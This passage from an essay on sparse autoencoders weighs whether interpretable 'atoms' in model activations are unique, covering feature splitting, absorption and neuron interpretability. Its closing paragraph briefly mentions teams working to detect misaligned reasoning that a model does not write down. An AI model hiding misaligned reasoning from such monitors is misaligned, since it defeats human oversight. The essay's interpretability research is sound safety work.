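| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words, and those latents' directions contained part of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues explain this with an example in which a parent feature, "pet", has two child features, "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one latent learns a mixture of all three features. With two latents, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn each feature separately.

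The effect disappeared when they also allowed 128 active latents in the smaller SAEs. They conclude that splitting may happen mainly because too few latents can be active at once. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that large SAEs can contain both parents and children, but dictionary size alone did not cause the temporary loss of the parent.

### What the tests can establish

The uniqueness theorem assumes that atoms exist, so it cannot be evidence for them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some readers may take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption. The recovery principle does not give a value for C. It predicts that "many" latents will persist, but does not specify whether "many" means 70 per cent or 20.

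*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. One alternative to the atomic theory is that common topics form dense regions in the activation space, and any good dictionary has to cover those regions.

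Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with k-means, which assigns each text to a single cluster. As the number of clusters grew, the clusters all tended to shrink, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents and added narrow ones. This makes simple clustering a less likely explanation for the persistent latents. An untrained network would be another useful comparison, since Gerasimov and colleagues found very few stable latents in an untrained GPT-2.

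The choice of models also limits the result. An embedding is the model's final output, so there are no later layers in which to test whether the network uses a latent. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream of a language model.

Features with more than one dimension are a further difficulty. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, for a feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere, a plain set of axes is not a stable solution under the usual sparsity penalty. For example, describing points on a circle of radius one exactly with four latents along the positive and negative axes takes an average coefficient total of 1.27. Adding four latents halfway between them lowers the average to 1.05, and more latents would bring it closer to 1. Training therefore favours further splitting, although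 no direction on the circle is special.

Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce such shapes if their activations are correlated. They selected twelve latents related to months and found that the activations of these latents alone reproduced the circular pattern of dates in the year. But twelve latents that divided up a two-dimensional feature would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that the months are atoms.

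They also used the latents of the largest Gemini SAE as stand-ins for atoms. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE fired on the word "transform" and on texts about the Transformers films or electrical transformers. A combination of 17 latents from the largest SAE reproduced its direction with a cosine similarity of 0.975. This shows how the larger dictionary separates the mixture, though the 17 parts may themselves be divisible.

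### Whether splitting is unavoidable

Dorrell reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about hierarchies, writing that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting" them. The two theories assume different training objectives. Dorrell's penalizes every active latent, while the atomic theory's allows an SAE to use up to K latents without penalty.

The earlier example with a parent direction p and a child direction c shows how a penalty differs from a limit on active latents. A penalty favours the absorbing dictionary, with latents along p and (p + c)/√2, over separate latents along p and c. If two latents can be active without a penalty, both dictionaries reconstruct the input p + c exactly. On the input 0.5p + c, the separate latents are still exact, but the absorbing dictionary has a squared error of 0.125 because its parent latent cannot have a negative coefficient. A limit on active latents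 therefore favours the separate latents when the strengths of p and c vary. Under a penalty, Dorrell's condition rules out a parent latent that is active whenever its child is, even when the strengths vary.

A limit that is too low favours absorption again, which is consistent with the return of the "a" latent at k = 128. Shi and colleagues also caution that Chanin and colleagues' proof of absorption considers only one series of dictionaries and assumes perpendicular features of fixed strength and no offsets. The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss along that series, but not that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

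Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in the largest Gemini SAE, including pairs that link food, potatoes and hash browns. They counted a pair if the parent was active on at least about 70 per cent of the inputs that activated the child. Because the child may sometimes be active without the parent, these pairs do not necessarily violate Dorrell's condition.

The two theories give similar conditions for features not to split. Dorrell shows that a set of features is stable at any angle if, whenever one feature is absent, the others can still take their extreme values. The atomic theory likewise requires features to vary separately. But the theories differ on what happens as the dictionary grows. Under a penalty, Dorrell's dictionary eventually has a latent for every separate direction in the data, while the recovery principle applies only to dictionaries smaller than the atomic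 one. Both could be right, in which case adding latents would help at first and later replace atoms with combinations.

### Positions on canonical units

Peng and colleagues expect that larger SAEs with a suitable limit on active latents will find more of the atoms, which would reduce the need for special designs such as Matryoshka SAEs. In Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to latents for other places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues interpret these latents as mixtures that share an atom, and suggest that the sparsity penalty was too strong. In their own SAEs, the median cosine between latents for prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, but they had also doubled k, the limit on active latents.

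Leask and colleagues instead recommend choosing a dictionary for each task. In practice, the two approaches are similar, because a researcher looking for atoms does not know M or K and so would have to train and compare several dictionaries too.

Even if the atoms are unique, they may be hard to interpret. Some researchers separate the claim that a network represents its variables as directions from the claim that a person could understand each direction in isolation. A network might have a direction that counts the steps of an internal procedure, like a loop counter in a computer program. No property of the input would match this direction, and the inputs that activate it most strongly would be a poor guide to what it does. Some knowledge may not have a direction. A network could follow the rule for moving a knight in chess through many small computations, none of which represents the rule.

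A more radical view is that a model's features need not form a dictionary. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, and some later computations read the "elephant" direction while others read the "size" direction. Either the animals or the attributes can describe an activation vector completely, but adding the two descriptions gives twice the vector. For example, if "large" is (1,0), "furry" is (0,1) and "bear" is (1,1), then a bear can be written as "bear" or as "large" plus "furry". Giving all three a coefficient of 1/2 produces the right sum, but none of those coefficients equals the value the later computations read.

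A computation that stores facts about elephants reads a single direction, and describing it with attributes would require up to 50 connections. This counts against the objection that the attributes are the real units because an elephant in this model is only a collection of them.

Under the atomic theory, the units would be the animals. If each text mentions one animal, the animal dictionary needs one active vector, while the attribute dictionary may need 50. The theorem could therefore be correct that the activations have only one efficient description, even though part of the model works with attributes. Uniqueness would not determine which variables the later layers use.

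A network's neurons are unique in another way, because the architecture fixes them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that neurons and their connections are already the natural units. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this mainly to flaws in the architecture and weak tools, whereas many researchers blamed superposition. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

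*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related evidence on language models from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent, and most neurons had a single identifiable role. If this holds widely, researchers could choose a basis without a uniqueness theorem. But a sparse set of active neurons can still be too large for a person to follow, as Arora and colleagues found with the question about Dallas.

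Some of the largest research teams no longer make a complete list of units their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes safety work that could have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved and detecting misaligned reasoning that the model does not write down. Neither change is evidence against atoms, since a monitor can detect misbehaviour without a complete or unique list of the model's features.
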